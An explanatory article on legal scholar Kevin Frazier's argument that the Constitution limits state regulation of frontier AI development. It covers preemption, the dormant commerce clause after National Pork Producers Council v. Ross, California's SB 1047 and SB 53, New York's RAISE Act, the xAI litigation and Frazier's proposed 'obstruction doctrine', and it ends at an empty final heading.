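# Kevin Frazier on State AI Laws and the Limits the Constitution Sets on Them

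## Kevin Frazier, state AI laws and the constitutional rules in dispute

Kevin Frazier is an American legal scholar who argues that states may regulate how people use artificial intelligence within their borders, but that the US Constitution keeps them from regulating how companies develop the most capable models. He runs a program on AI innovation and law at the University of Texas School of Law and is a senior editor at Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. His faculty page, Texas Law's *Kevin Frazier*, lists earlier jobs at Google and Cloudflare, a fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI, and a working group he founded that helps AI companies such as Anthropic with their internal governance. The author note to *The Obstruction Doctrine* (2026) lists two think-tank posts, as an adjunct research fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute and a senior fellow at the Abundance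 Institute, which promotes new technology. His frequent co-author is Adam Thierer, a resident senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

Frazier put his thesis most plainly to a House Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), he argued that developing frontier models is a national undertaking, while each state may write rules for the use of those systems inside its borders. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and statutes usually define it by the computing power used to train it.) States would keep their power to police unfair and deceptive practices, to set standards for what their own agencies buy, and to require disclosures in particular settings. He added that states gain no extra authority when Congress fails to act on a national problem. That point matters a good deal to his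 argument because Congress had passed no law on frontier models when he testified.

Frazier's main texts on the subject date from April 2025 to July 2026. Thierer gives the dates of several in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*.

- **7 April 2025:** "Federalist Solutions to AI Regulation", in Law & Liberty.
- **9 May 2025:** Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, urged Congress to displace state laws, after legislators had introduced a thousand AI bills in little more than four months.
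- **3 June 2025:** Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, answered questions about a federal ban, for a fixed period, on enforcing certain state AI laws, which later failed in Congress.
- **30 June 2025:** "Preempting Fragmentation", in the National Law Review, likened that moratorium to the founders' decision to centralize economic regulation, according to Texas Law.
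- **25 August 2025:** The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* set out his case that state AI laws reach too far.
- **18 September 2025:** the House testimony, which he also turned into an essay, *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*.
- **23 September 2025:** Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, proposed a way to run policy experiments within the federal system.
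- **4 February 2026:** Frazier and Thierer (2026), in *Congress Should Lead On AI Policy, Not The States*, made the case to practicing lawyers.
- **28 July 2026:** *The Obstruction Doctrine*, from Cato, proposed a new constitutional test for state laws.

Frazier has kept publishing since, mostly on related subjects. In an August 2026 essay, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on the Kayla Test* (2026), he asks what the country owes places like West Virginia that host data centers but see little of the benefit. In another August paper, he asks whether a private body could constitutionally oversee frontier models, as FINRA, the industry organization, polices American stockbrokers. The abstract, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), describes the dangers of bioweapons and loss of control as prevalent and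 inadequately mitigated. This is stronger than his wording a month earlier in the Cato paper, which described states as reacting to "certain hypothetical risks". Either way, his disagreement with the states is mainly about who should act. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), published in September, discusses the drain of experts from universities.

### Preemption and the dormant commerce clause

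A state law can fall to national power in two ways, and Frazier relies on both.

Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law under Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law supreme. Congress can expressly override state rules in a statute. If it doesn't, a court may still find that a state rule conflicts with federal law, or that Congress has taken over the whole field. Every form of preemption requires a federal law. A different policy preference in Washington is not enough, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog pointed out in criticizing the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws.

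The commerce clause gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from it a rule, called the dormant commerce clause, that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce even when Congress has passed no law. The Constitution does not state this rule explicitly, and some justices have criticized the inference. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023), summarizing a challenge to a California pork law, listed three kinds of state law that the challengers said the rule forbids.

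The first is a law that discriminates against outsiders. In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), the Supreme Court refused to enforce New York rules that kept out-of-state dairy farmers from selling milk below the minimum price New York guaranteed its own farmers.

The next test is Pike balancing, named after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under this test, courts strike down a neutral state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes in the state, though they could do the work more efficiently elsewhere, and the Supreme Court struck down the order.

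Extraterritoriality, the reach of a state's law to conduct outside that state, is the strand that matters most for Frazier and also the weakest. Its best-known source is *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). Connecticut had required out-of-state beer merchants to affirm that their prices there were no higher than in neighboring states, and the Court criticized laws whose practical effect is to control commerce wholly outside the state. Lawyers read that language as a general ban for years, until the pork case.

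### National Pork Producers Council v. Ross

In November 2018 about 63% of California voters approved Proposition 12. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs, or their immediate offspring, whose confinement prevents them from lying down, standing up, stretching their limbs or turning around. The ban applies wherever the farm is. California imports almost all its pork, so companies in other states would initially bear most of the cost of compliance.

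Two trade groups, the National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation, sued. They estimated that compliance would raise production costs by 9.2% at the farm. They also alleged that, because processors cut up a single hog and ship the parts all over the country, farmers would have to follow California's rules even if most of the animal went elsewhere. A district court dismissed the complaint for failing to state a legal claim, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. The Supreme Court affirmed on 11 May 2023 in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. Because the case ended at that stage, no court tested the producers' figures. The courts decided only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation.

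The producers had conceded that Proposition 12 treats California and out-of-state farmers alike, which left them two theories. All nine justices rejected the first, an "almost per se" rule against any state law that in practice controls commerce outside the state. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, read *Baldwin*, *Healy* and a similar liquor case as decisions about price laws that protected local sellers. He also thought the proposed rule would reach too many state laws, and the full opinion at FindLaw gives examples: state income taxes push people to move, environmental laws affect where companies build factories, and libel and securities laws change behavior far away. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) treats this rejection as the main way the decision narrowed the doctrine.

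The other theory was Pike balancing, and here the Court came apart. The justices divided over two separate points.

Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett said a court could not do the weighing at all. The farmers' costs were in dollars, while Californians had voted on moral grounds and out of concern for their health, and the three justices saw no legal standard for comparing the two. The other six justices thought courts could do it.

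Gorsuch and Thomas, this time with Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, also found that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, which a plaintiff must do before a court begins any weighing. They relied on *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), which upheld a ban on oil producers running gas stations. Under that reasoning, the clause protects the interstate market, not any particular firm's way of doing business. Pork producers could change their barns, separate their California supply, or leave the California market to competitors. Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed, joined by Samuel Alito, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson, and Barrett sided with them on this point. Roberts distinguished compliance costs from harm to the market as a whole, and he counted the pressure on farmers who did not want to sell in California as harm to the market.

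Six justices thought courts could weigh the costs against the benefits, and five thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden. Only four accepted both points, so the producers lost by five votes to four. Barrett rejected the first point, and Sotomayor and Kagan rejected the second.

The justices disagreed about what this means for the next case. Kavanaugh treated the four-justice passage on burden as controlling and concluded that a better-pleaded challenge could succeed, perhaps even against Proposition 12. Gorsuch answered in a footnote that the judgment depended equally on both passages. A company challenging a state AI law could therefore still bring a Pike claim, and would probably want to plead harm to the whole market rather than its own compliance costs. It would also have to overcome the part of the opinion in which five justices urged "extreme caution" before a court strikes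 down a law that does not discriminate.

The Court left open whether a state law that directly regulates transactions wholly in other states is always invalid. The producers had cited *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which four justices refused to enforce an Illinois securities law because it governed transactions wholly outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. Gorsuch distinguished that case in a footnote because Proposition 12 covers only pork that companies choose to sell in California. He mentioned the view that laws like the Illinois one test the "horizontal separation of powers", which is close to what scholars call horizontal federalism, the constitutional relations among states. *The Territoriality Principle Without a Clause*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, asks which provision of the Constitution contains this principle and finds no clear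 answer in the opinion. It adds that states routinely apply their own law to conduct elsewhere.

Kavanaugh, writing alone, suggested three possible sources for a limit: the Full Faith and Credit Clause, which makes states respect one another's laws; the Import-Export Clause, which restricts state duties on imports and exports; and the Privileges and Immunities Clause, which protects citizens of one state in their dealings with another. In his Regulatory Review essay, Frazier cites the same three, along with the dormant commerce clause, as sources of a constitutional ban on extraterritorial laws. Kavanaugh was more careful. He took no position on whether any such argument would win and said only that the questions deserved a closer look in a later case. Frazier responds to the pork decision itself by arguing that an AI model, unlike a pig, differs depending on whose rules governed how it was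 made.

In a passage written for three justices, Gorsuch also told the producers that if their industry really needed a single national rule, they could ask Congress for one, and Congress could preempt the state laws.

### The frontier AI laws

The dispute over model development is mostly about three measures from California and New York. All three use the same technical threshold, more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, but their requirements for developers differ greatly.

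California's SB 1047 was the most demanding. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and build in a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have required a yearly outside audit from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected in part that the bill singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether anyone would use them in high-risk settings. This objection is similar to Frazier's own distinction between development and use.

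SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, eleven days after Frazier's House testimony. It is mostly a disclosure statute, and it does not prescribe a training method or let the state block a release. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowing employees.

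New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) exists in two versions, and criticism of one does not always apply to the other. Like SB 1047, the text the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the New York bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It applied to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended version drops the deployment ban, keeps the duties to publish and report, and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows in 2027, according to Fox News (2026).

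| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money threshold | Training cost above $100 million | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Training compute cost above $100 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
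| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois has since enacted a law that, like the other two, centers on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

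## The argument that state training rules reach beyond state borders

Frazier's objection to state rules on model development rests on a technical claim: companies cannot train a different AI model for each state. He made the argument in his Regulatory Review essay and his House testimony, and he and Thierer developed it in their essay for lawyers, which the R Street Institute also published. He does not number the steps himself, but the argument runs roughly like this:

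1. No state may project its law into another state.
2. A developer trains a frontier model once, over several months, and cannot train a separate version for each state.
3. A state rule on training therefore changes the model that everyone in the country gets.
4. The pork case does not save such a rule, because farmers could raise pigs for California separately.

Frazier also argues that when a New York rule changes the AI models of people in Ohio, it binds those people without their consent, because they cannot vote out New York legislators. If all of this is right, a state training rule is unconstitutional even if it is sensible and Congress never acts.

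### Where the ban on reaching across borders comes from

In the Regulatory Review essay, Frazier treats the ban as absolute, with no exception for a state that means well or whose experiment other states could learn from. He concedes that scholars and courts disagree about which clause the ban comes from, and that nearly any law about the digital economy may affect other states. But he argues that an unclear rule can still be enforceable.

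Three of the four clauses Frazier lists would do little for an AI company. The Import-Export Clause is about duties on goods. The Privileges and Immunities Clause does not protect corporations, as the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh note in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Dormant Commerce Clause and Geolocation*. They read the Full Faith and Credit Clause, together with the guarantee of due process, as stopping a state from regulating outside conduct that has no significant contact with the state. A company with paying users in New York would have trouble claiming it has no such contact there. The fourth is the dormant commerce clause, which the Supreme Court in the pork case refused to read as a near-automatic ban on state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere.

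Goldsmith and Volokh, writing before the pork ruling, had the same worry as Gorsuch, that a broad ban would cover too many ordinary laws. A company operating in fifty states has to learn and obey fifty sets of laws. McDonald's writes different franchise contracts for different states, and probably does most of that work at its headquarters. Other companies find it easier to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere.

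In his testimony, Frazier also uses a milder standard. He says a state may not "intentionally and substantially interfere" with another state's freedom, and he accepts that the Court has tolerated some spillover. This standard is easier to defend, but a court applying it would have to decide how much interference is substantial. That inquiry is close to Pike balancing, and its outcome would depend on the facts about training.

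In the R Street Institute essay, Frazier and Thierer object to Albany and Sacramento setting standards for labs outside their borders. That objection fits New York much better than California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters. When California tells them how to manage safety, it is regulating companies based in the state, even though the effects reach beyond it.

### Whether a developer can vary a model by state

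Frazier is right about pretraining, the most expensive stage of training. In this stage, a developer runs a huge amount of text and other data through a neural network, often for months, and adjusts the numerical weights that determine how the model responds. In the blog version of his testimony, Frazier calls training two frontier models, one for the Bay Area and one for everyone else, a billion-dollar undertaking. No developer would train a separate model for each of the fifty states. The R Street Institute essay goes further, saying that even the richest labs could not afford to train to two standards, though the only source it cites for this is Thierer's own House testimony.

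But developers keep changing a model after pretraining. They fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples, which adjusts the weights again. They add filters that block certain requests or answers without changing the weights. They can also decline to offer the model in a particular place.

Filters are the easiest of these to vary by state, at least when people use the model through the developer's own service. A Minnesota law that took effect in August 2026 bans AI tools that generate realistic intimate body parts missing from the original image, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A company could block such requests from users in Minnesota without retraining its model.

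Developers could also fine-tune a version for each state, but that would be awkward because they would have to test and update every version separately. Frazier and Thierer warn too that a subtle change in training can have lasting effects on a model's behavior, much as swapping sugar and salt ruins a batch of cookies.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which sued Colorado in 2026 over a law on algorithmic discrimination, has described a similar range of options. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued that complying would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining" its Grok model. The methods it listed include re-weighting the training data, which implies new training, and hard-coding more guardrails, which does not necessarily require it.

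*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, makes the fullest case against Frazier's technical premise. It draws on two cases. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a federal district court struck down a New York law on adult content because internet publishers at the time had no practical way to tell New Yorkers from other users. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required certain pornography sites to verify users' ages, and acknowledged how much the internet had changed. The essay concludes that companies can now locate users and switch features on or off by state, so anyone challenging a state AI law needs concrete evidence that compliance is infeasible.

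*Paxton* was a free speech case, and the essay has to stretch it to cover interstate commerce. The essay's examples also concern access to a service and its features, and it names no AI company that keeps separate models for separate states. Still, it seems right that the challenger should have to prove infeasibility, and Frazier has not proved it for rules that a filter could satisfy.

Frazier's argument is stronger for other rules. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it can no longer control which version people in a given state use. Some duties, including several in SB 1047, apply before there is a finished model to filter. A company also can't build a full shutdown that works only in California. So whether a state rule can affect only that state depends on what it requires and how the company releases the model.

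### Pigs and models

Frazier told the House subcommittee that "a pig is a pig" to draw two contrasts with AI models. Farmers could keep pigs meant for California apart from the rest, and California's rules did not change the product itself.

The justices disagreed about whether farmers could keep the pigs apart. *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, quotes Kavanaugh's view that separating individual pigs by destination would be prohibitively expensive and "practically all but impossible". He also thought that many producers could not afford to give up California, which buys 13% of the country's pork. If Kavanaugh was right, the Court let California set the terms for much of a national industry, and pigs seem much more like AI models in this respect than Frazier suggests.

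The change in the product is a better distinction, though its legal significance is unclear. The Court's reasons for rejecting a near-automatic ban did not depend on whether the pork was different. The distinction could matter more to a court measuring the burden on commerce. California's rules might make pork a little more expensive in Ohio, while a state's AI training rules might mean that users there get different answers or have to wait for the model.

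Frazier's argument also works only if cost counts as compulsion. A developer that dislikes New York's law can legally stop serving New York, just as a pork producer can stop selling to California. Four justices thought that option was enough to answer the pork producers, but the other five did not. A company that cannot divide its only model would have a stronger claim of burden than the pork producers did.

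The comparison with pigs therefore helps Frazier more under Pike balancing than under a ban on extraterritorial laws. But Pike also requires a court to weigh a law's local benefits, which Frazier does not do in the testimony or in either essay. He told the subcommittee that AI had made it easier for bad actors to create and use biological weapons and that defenses had not kept up. He used this to show that the problem is national, but a state's lawyers could use the same passage to show that a safety rule has large local benefits.

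### The argument from consent

Frazier traces this argument to the years before the Constitution, when states imposed burdens on outsiders who had no say in their laws. New York, for instance, charged every vessel that passed through its waters. He thinks a state does the same when it dictates how companies train models for the whole country. He quotes the RAISE Act's sponsor, who said the bill would keep people safe in the city, the state, the country and the world. Frazier takes this as a tacit admission that New York was trying to regulate beyond its borders.

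The quotation is weak evidence, because a legislator can hope that a law will help people elsewhere without claiming authority over them, and sponsors tend to talk up their bills.

A larger problem is that the argument applies to every state law with effects elsewhere. Frazier acknowledges that emissions rules work in a similar way, but argues that AI is distinct because losing or waiting for the best models would be far worse for people than an inconvenience. The stakes may be higher with AI, but people in Ohio had no more say over California's car rules than they have over its AI rules.

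A state's decision not to regulate AI can also affect people in other states. If a state leaves its AI companies alone and someone uses one of their models to make a pathogen, people elsewhere bear the consequences, and they had no vote on that policy either. But they can all vote for Congress, which can override any state, and Frazier himself prefers that remedy. Congress's power to act answers much of the complaint about consent and makes it less obvious that judges should step in first.

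### Four duties applied to one model

The argument is easier to judge when applied to specific duties. Suppose a lab outside New York sells access to its models in every state. It has just finished a new model, and its own tests show that the model gives real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon.

A ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, like the one in SB 1047 and in the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would probably force the lab to change the model by retraining it, fine-tuning it or adding filters. The lab could try to limit the change to New York users, but a person in Ohio could still use the unprotected version to harm New Yorkers, so a careful lab would probably make the change everywhere. The lab could also avoid the New York bill by staying out of the state. Frazier's argument is still strongest for this kind of ban, because in practice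 it would change the model that everyone gets.

The yearly outside audit that SB 1047 would also have required is different because it would leave the model unchanged. The auditor would read documents, interview staff and write a report at the lab's expense. An audit would affect the model only if the auditor measured the lab against a state safety standard, and then the objection would be to the standard rather than the audit. According to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, California's newer SB 813 provides for the state to certify independent organizations that verify companies' safety claims. Checking a company's own claims does not by itself require a different model.

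A lab does not have to change its model to publish a safety framework either. Even if the law also holds the lab to what it has published, the lab chose the contents. Bad publicity might push it to do better, but that pressure would come from readers and customers.

Labs send incident reports to a state office after something has gone wrong. California and New York set different deadlines, but a lab can meet both by following the shorter one for each incident, without changing how it trains its models.

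SB 53 and the RAISE Act as signed mainly require companies to publish and report information, so the argument about training hardly applies to them. Frazier could reply that paperwork delays releases, which affects users everywhere. He told the subcommittee that "progress delayed" is progress denied. But a delay caused by writing a report is an ordinary compliance burden, and a company would need strong evidence to show that it clearly exceeded the local benefit.

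Timing explains some of the mismatch. When Frazier wrote in August 2025 that New York's bill would probably make labs change their training, the bill still contained the release ban. By February 2026 Governor Hochul and the legislators had agreed to drop the ban, and Frazier and Thierer acknowledged in the R Street Institute essay that both states' laws were more moderate than their earlier versions. Their remaining objection, that two states should not set a national standard, does not depend on whether labs can train a second version of a model. They pointed to Hochul's boast that New York had set such a standard.

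### Scholars and lawsuits

Courts have said very little about these questions. In *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, an essay from about November 2025, the Vanderbilt law student Thomas Farlow noted that nobody had yet asked a court to rule on the main state AI laws under the dormant commerce clause. Farlow cites Frazier and takes much the same view. He argues that if a patchwork of state laws brought AI development to a halt, the burden would almost certainly fail the *Pike* test. It is far from clear that state laws would have that effect. Farlow also adds up the effects of many laws, and he relies on the broad language of *Healy* without discussing the pork case.

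The Notice & Comment post is more skeptical, at least about suits by the federal government. President Trump's December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, including on the ground that they burden interstate commerce. The post, written about a leaked draft of the order, argues that courts should refuse to hear many such cases. The usual plaintiff is a company that stands to lose money, and a president who could bring these suits would gain power over interstate commerce that the Constitution gives to Congress. This argument would not stop AI companies from suing, and the post says the internet looks like a natural fit for a separate line of cases, on trains and trucks, about conflicting state rules.

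On 9 April 2026, in *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI asked a federal court in Denver to block Colorado's SB 24-205, which would have required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Along with free speech and other claims, xAI made an argument very close to Frazier's. According to Barnes & Thornburg's summary of the complaint, xAI argued that the law would apply to any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever it was built, and that it would fail the Pike test because xAI might have to retrain its models nationwide. xAI stressed that it has no offices in Colorado, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. The industry group NetChoice has also said that the law violates the dormant commerce clause.

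The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later but argued only that the law violates equal protection. Its complaint doesn't mention effects on other states, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out. The omission is weak evidence of the department's view on those effects, because the department entered under a section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that deals with equal protection cases.

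The court has had little chance to consider the commerce claim. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement to pause enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado's attorney general also promised not to enforce the law or any replacement until he had finished writing rules for it, according to Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). Colorado then replaced the law with SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In October 2026 Mills reported that the suit was still pending and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on the proposed rules later that month.

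xAI has attacked two other state AI laws on different grounds. It challenged the Minnesota image law only under the First Amendment, and a judge refused an injunction in September 2026, mainly because the company had waited too long to sue. Its case against a California law on disclosing training data is largely about trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

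The new Colorado statute may also weaken the best test case for Frazier's argument. The old duty of reasonable care could have forced a developer to change its model. The new statute, as Mills describes it, mainly requires developers to give their business customers documents about intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. If xAI redirects its suit to the new law, it will have a harder time arguing that Colorado is making it retrain Grok for the whole country.

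## The obstruction doctrine, Frazier's proposed test for state laws

The pork case made arguments based on the dormant commerce clause harder to win. In his July 2026 Cato paper, Frazier admits that critics can cite the decision against such arguments, and he doubts that the clause is still a reliable way to strike down state laws that constrain people elsewhere. He proposes a different test, which he calls the obstruction doctrine. Under it, a state law would be unconstitutional if it closed off a national market, fragmented a subject that needs one national rule, or hindered a sustained federal initiative.

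The doctrine takes its name from a distinction between burdening commerce and obstructing it. A road toll burdens commerce, for instance, while a refusal to let a bus company use the road at all obstructs it. Frazier would have courts ask whether a law undermines something the union needs to function, such as the free movement of goods, before turning to the usual questions about discrimination and burden. He stresses that the doctrine would only remove state laws and would give Congress no new powers. If Congress had no authority over a subject, there might be no rule at all.

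### The bus line from Seattle to Portland

Frazier takes all three tests from *Buck v. Kuykendall*, a 1925 decision that he thinks most constitutional scholars have overlooked. Buck, who lived in Washington State, wanted to run buses between Seattle and Portland on a highway built partly with federal money. Oregon approved the line, and Buck met Washington's rules for vehicles. But he also needed a certificate from Washington stating that "public convenience and necessity" required the service. Officials refused to issue it because they thought the two cities already had enough transport.

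The Supreme Court ruled for Buck. Justice Louis Brandeis accepted that a state may charge for the upkeep of its highways and make safety rules for them. Ten years earlier, in *Hendrick v. Maryland*, the Court had let Maryland make nonresidents register before driving on its roads. In Brandeis's view the Washington certificate was different because its main purpose was to prevent competition. Frazier finds three faults in the opinion and turns each into a test:

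- Washington was deciding who could use the highway, rather than how they used it. This becomes the market access test.
- Officials were judging whether interstate service was already sufficient, which Brandeis considered a federal question. This becomes the uniformity test.
- The refusal defeated the purpose Congress had when it paid for interstate highways. This becomes the federal initiatives test.

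The link to uniformity is loose. Brandeis was discussing who should judge whether a route has enough buses, and the words Frazier quotes do not mention a need for the same rule everywhere. According to the summary printed with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), the refusal violated the commerce clause and defeated the purpose of the federal highway acts.

### Milk, trains and trucks

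Frazier's leading case on market access is *Great A&P Tea Co. v. Cottrell* (1976). Mississippi barred milk from any state that had not agreed to accept Mississippi's milk. When a Maryland company applied to sell milk from its Louisiana operation, Mississippi refused because it had no such agreement with Louisiana, although officials found nothing wrong with the milk. The Supreme Court struck down the rule. Frazier takes from Justice William Brennan's opinion that a trade barrier is still a barrier even if states can negotiate their way around it. He extends the point to any law that blocks out-of-state competitors or diverts interstate traffic, whatever reason the state gives.

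The uniformity test relies on *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945). Arizona penalized railroads for running trains of more than 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars. Freight trains at the time often had more than 125 cars, so railroads had to break them up on entering the state and reassemble them on leaving. Arizona said the limit was for safety, and Congress had declined to pass a law on the subject, but the Court still struck down the limit, reasoning that only Congress could regulate train length. The Court had already said in *Cooley v. Board of Wardens*, in the 1850s, that some subjects need a single national rule and others need local variety. It put harbor pilots in the local group and upheld Pennsylvania's law on them.

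Frazier adds that a subject can stop being local as the economy changes, and his main example is data centers. He cites drone strikes on Amazon's cloud facilities in the Persian Gulf region as a sign that where data centers are located is now a matter of national security, and he concludes that hundreds of counties cannot be free to ban them. This would extend the doctrine far beyond trains. Zoning is about as local as regulation gets, so if it can become a national subject, it's hard to identify a subject that couldn't.

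The case on federal initiatives is *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), in which the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot double-trailer trucks that neighboring states allowed. Frazier pairs it with *Raymond Motor Transportation v. Rice* (1978), in which Wisconsin's rules required truckers pulling two trailers to detach one before entering the state and hire a second driver to haul it across. Some companies drove around Wisconsin instead. Frazier points out that the justices in *Kassel* named no federal statute or program that Iowa had interfered with. He thinks they inferred the federal interest from decades of spending on roads, and he would let courts do the same for the internet and the power grid.

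*Kassel* is weaker support than Frazier suggests. He presents the key passage as the Court's holding, but only four justices joined that opinion. Brennan and Thurgood Marshall cast the other two votes against Iowa, and Brennan relied on evidence that its lawmakers had protectionist motives.

The tests also overlap. Frazier lists *Morgan v. Virginia* (1946), about a state law segregating bus passengers, under market access, but the passage he quotes from Justice Hugo Black's concurrence is about a carrier's need for uniform rules along its route.

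### The RAISE Act and SB 1047 under the tests

Frazier argues that New York's RAISE Act, even as amended, fails the uniformity test, again because a developer cannot train models to suit every state at once. But none of the duties he lists (publishing safety protocols, submitting to a new oversight office and reporting incidents) is a rule about training.

They also fit well with California's. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, which goes through the two laws clause by clause, finds that they define catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents identically and that most of their main duties are nearly identical.

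| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act, amended | How a large lab could meet both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Nearly identical | One document |
| Report on each new model | Publish by the time of release | Nearly identical | One report |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Report to both states by the shorter deadline |
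| Registration | None | File details of owners and contacts, renew every two years and pay a share of the office's costs | File in New York |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel | None | Follow California's rule |

A lab could therefore run one compliance program for both states, with a few additions for each. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), by contrast, Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks while Arkansas required straight ones, so a trucker had to change them to drive legally between the states. The Court struck down the Illinois law. None of the differences in Gluck's comparison creates that kind of conflict.

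The two laws could still diverge. New York's regulators can write their own rules, as Gluck notes, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions. Illinois now has a similar law, and every additional state makes a mismatch more likely. New York's shorter deadline may also become the working national standard, a mild version of Frazier's warning that the strictest state will end up in charge.

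The registration rule is the New York provision closest to the law in *Buck*, but it is more like the registration that the Court upheld in *Hendrick*. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current filing, which requires names, addresses, ownership and a fee. Washington's officials could refuse Buck a certificate because they thought there were enough buses. Nothing in Gluck's account lets New York's officials refuse a lab because the market has enough AI models.

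Frazier could reply that it does not matter whether today's laws are compatible. His test is whether the subject can tolerate "the cacophony of 50 different answers", and he thinks frontier AI governance cannot. The result then depends heavily on how broadly a judge defines the subject. In *Southern Pacific* the subject was the length of trains, which is much narrower than the governance of railroads. Labs could cope with the nuisance of fifty different deadlines for reporting incidents, but fifty different rules on how to train a model would be much worse.

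Florida offers a better candidate for the uniformity test. Its attorney general wants to stop OpenAI from developing its AI products until a court finds them safe, according to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026). If Florida won, the order would delay new models for OpenAI's customers everywhere, and OpenAI could not avoid the delay by completing more paperwork.

Frazier puts California's vetoed SB 1047 under market access instead, objecting that its shutdown, audit and risk assessment duties would have applied to companies with only marginal connections to California. Frazier calls this a state "conditioning market access" on rules that Congress never authorized. But most product standards set conditions on market access. Proposition 12 made access to California's pork market depend on how farmers elsewhere kept their pigs, and the Supreme Court upheld it. Unlike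 Mississippi, which excluded milk it had no complaint about, California would have set a safety standard for the product itself and applied it to California companies as well. The bill would have been more vulnerable under the uniformity test, because some of its duties would have applied before training began.

### Whether the doctrine escapes the pork case

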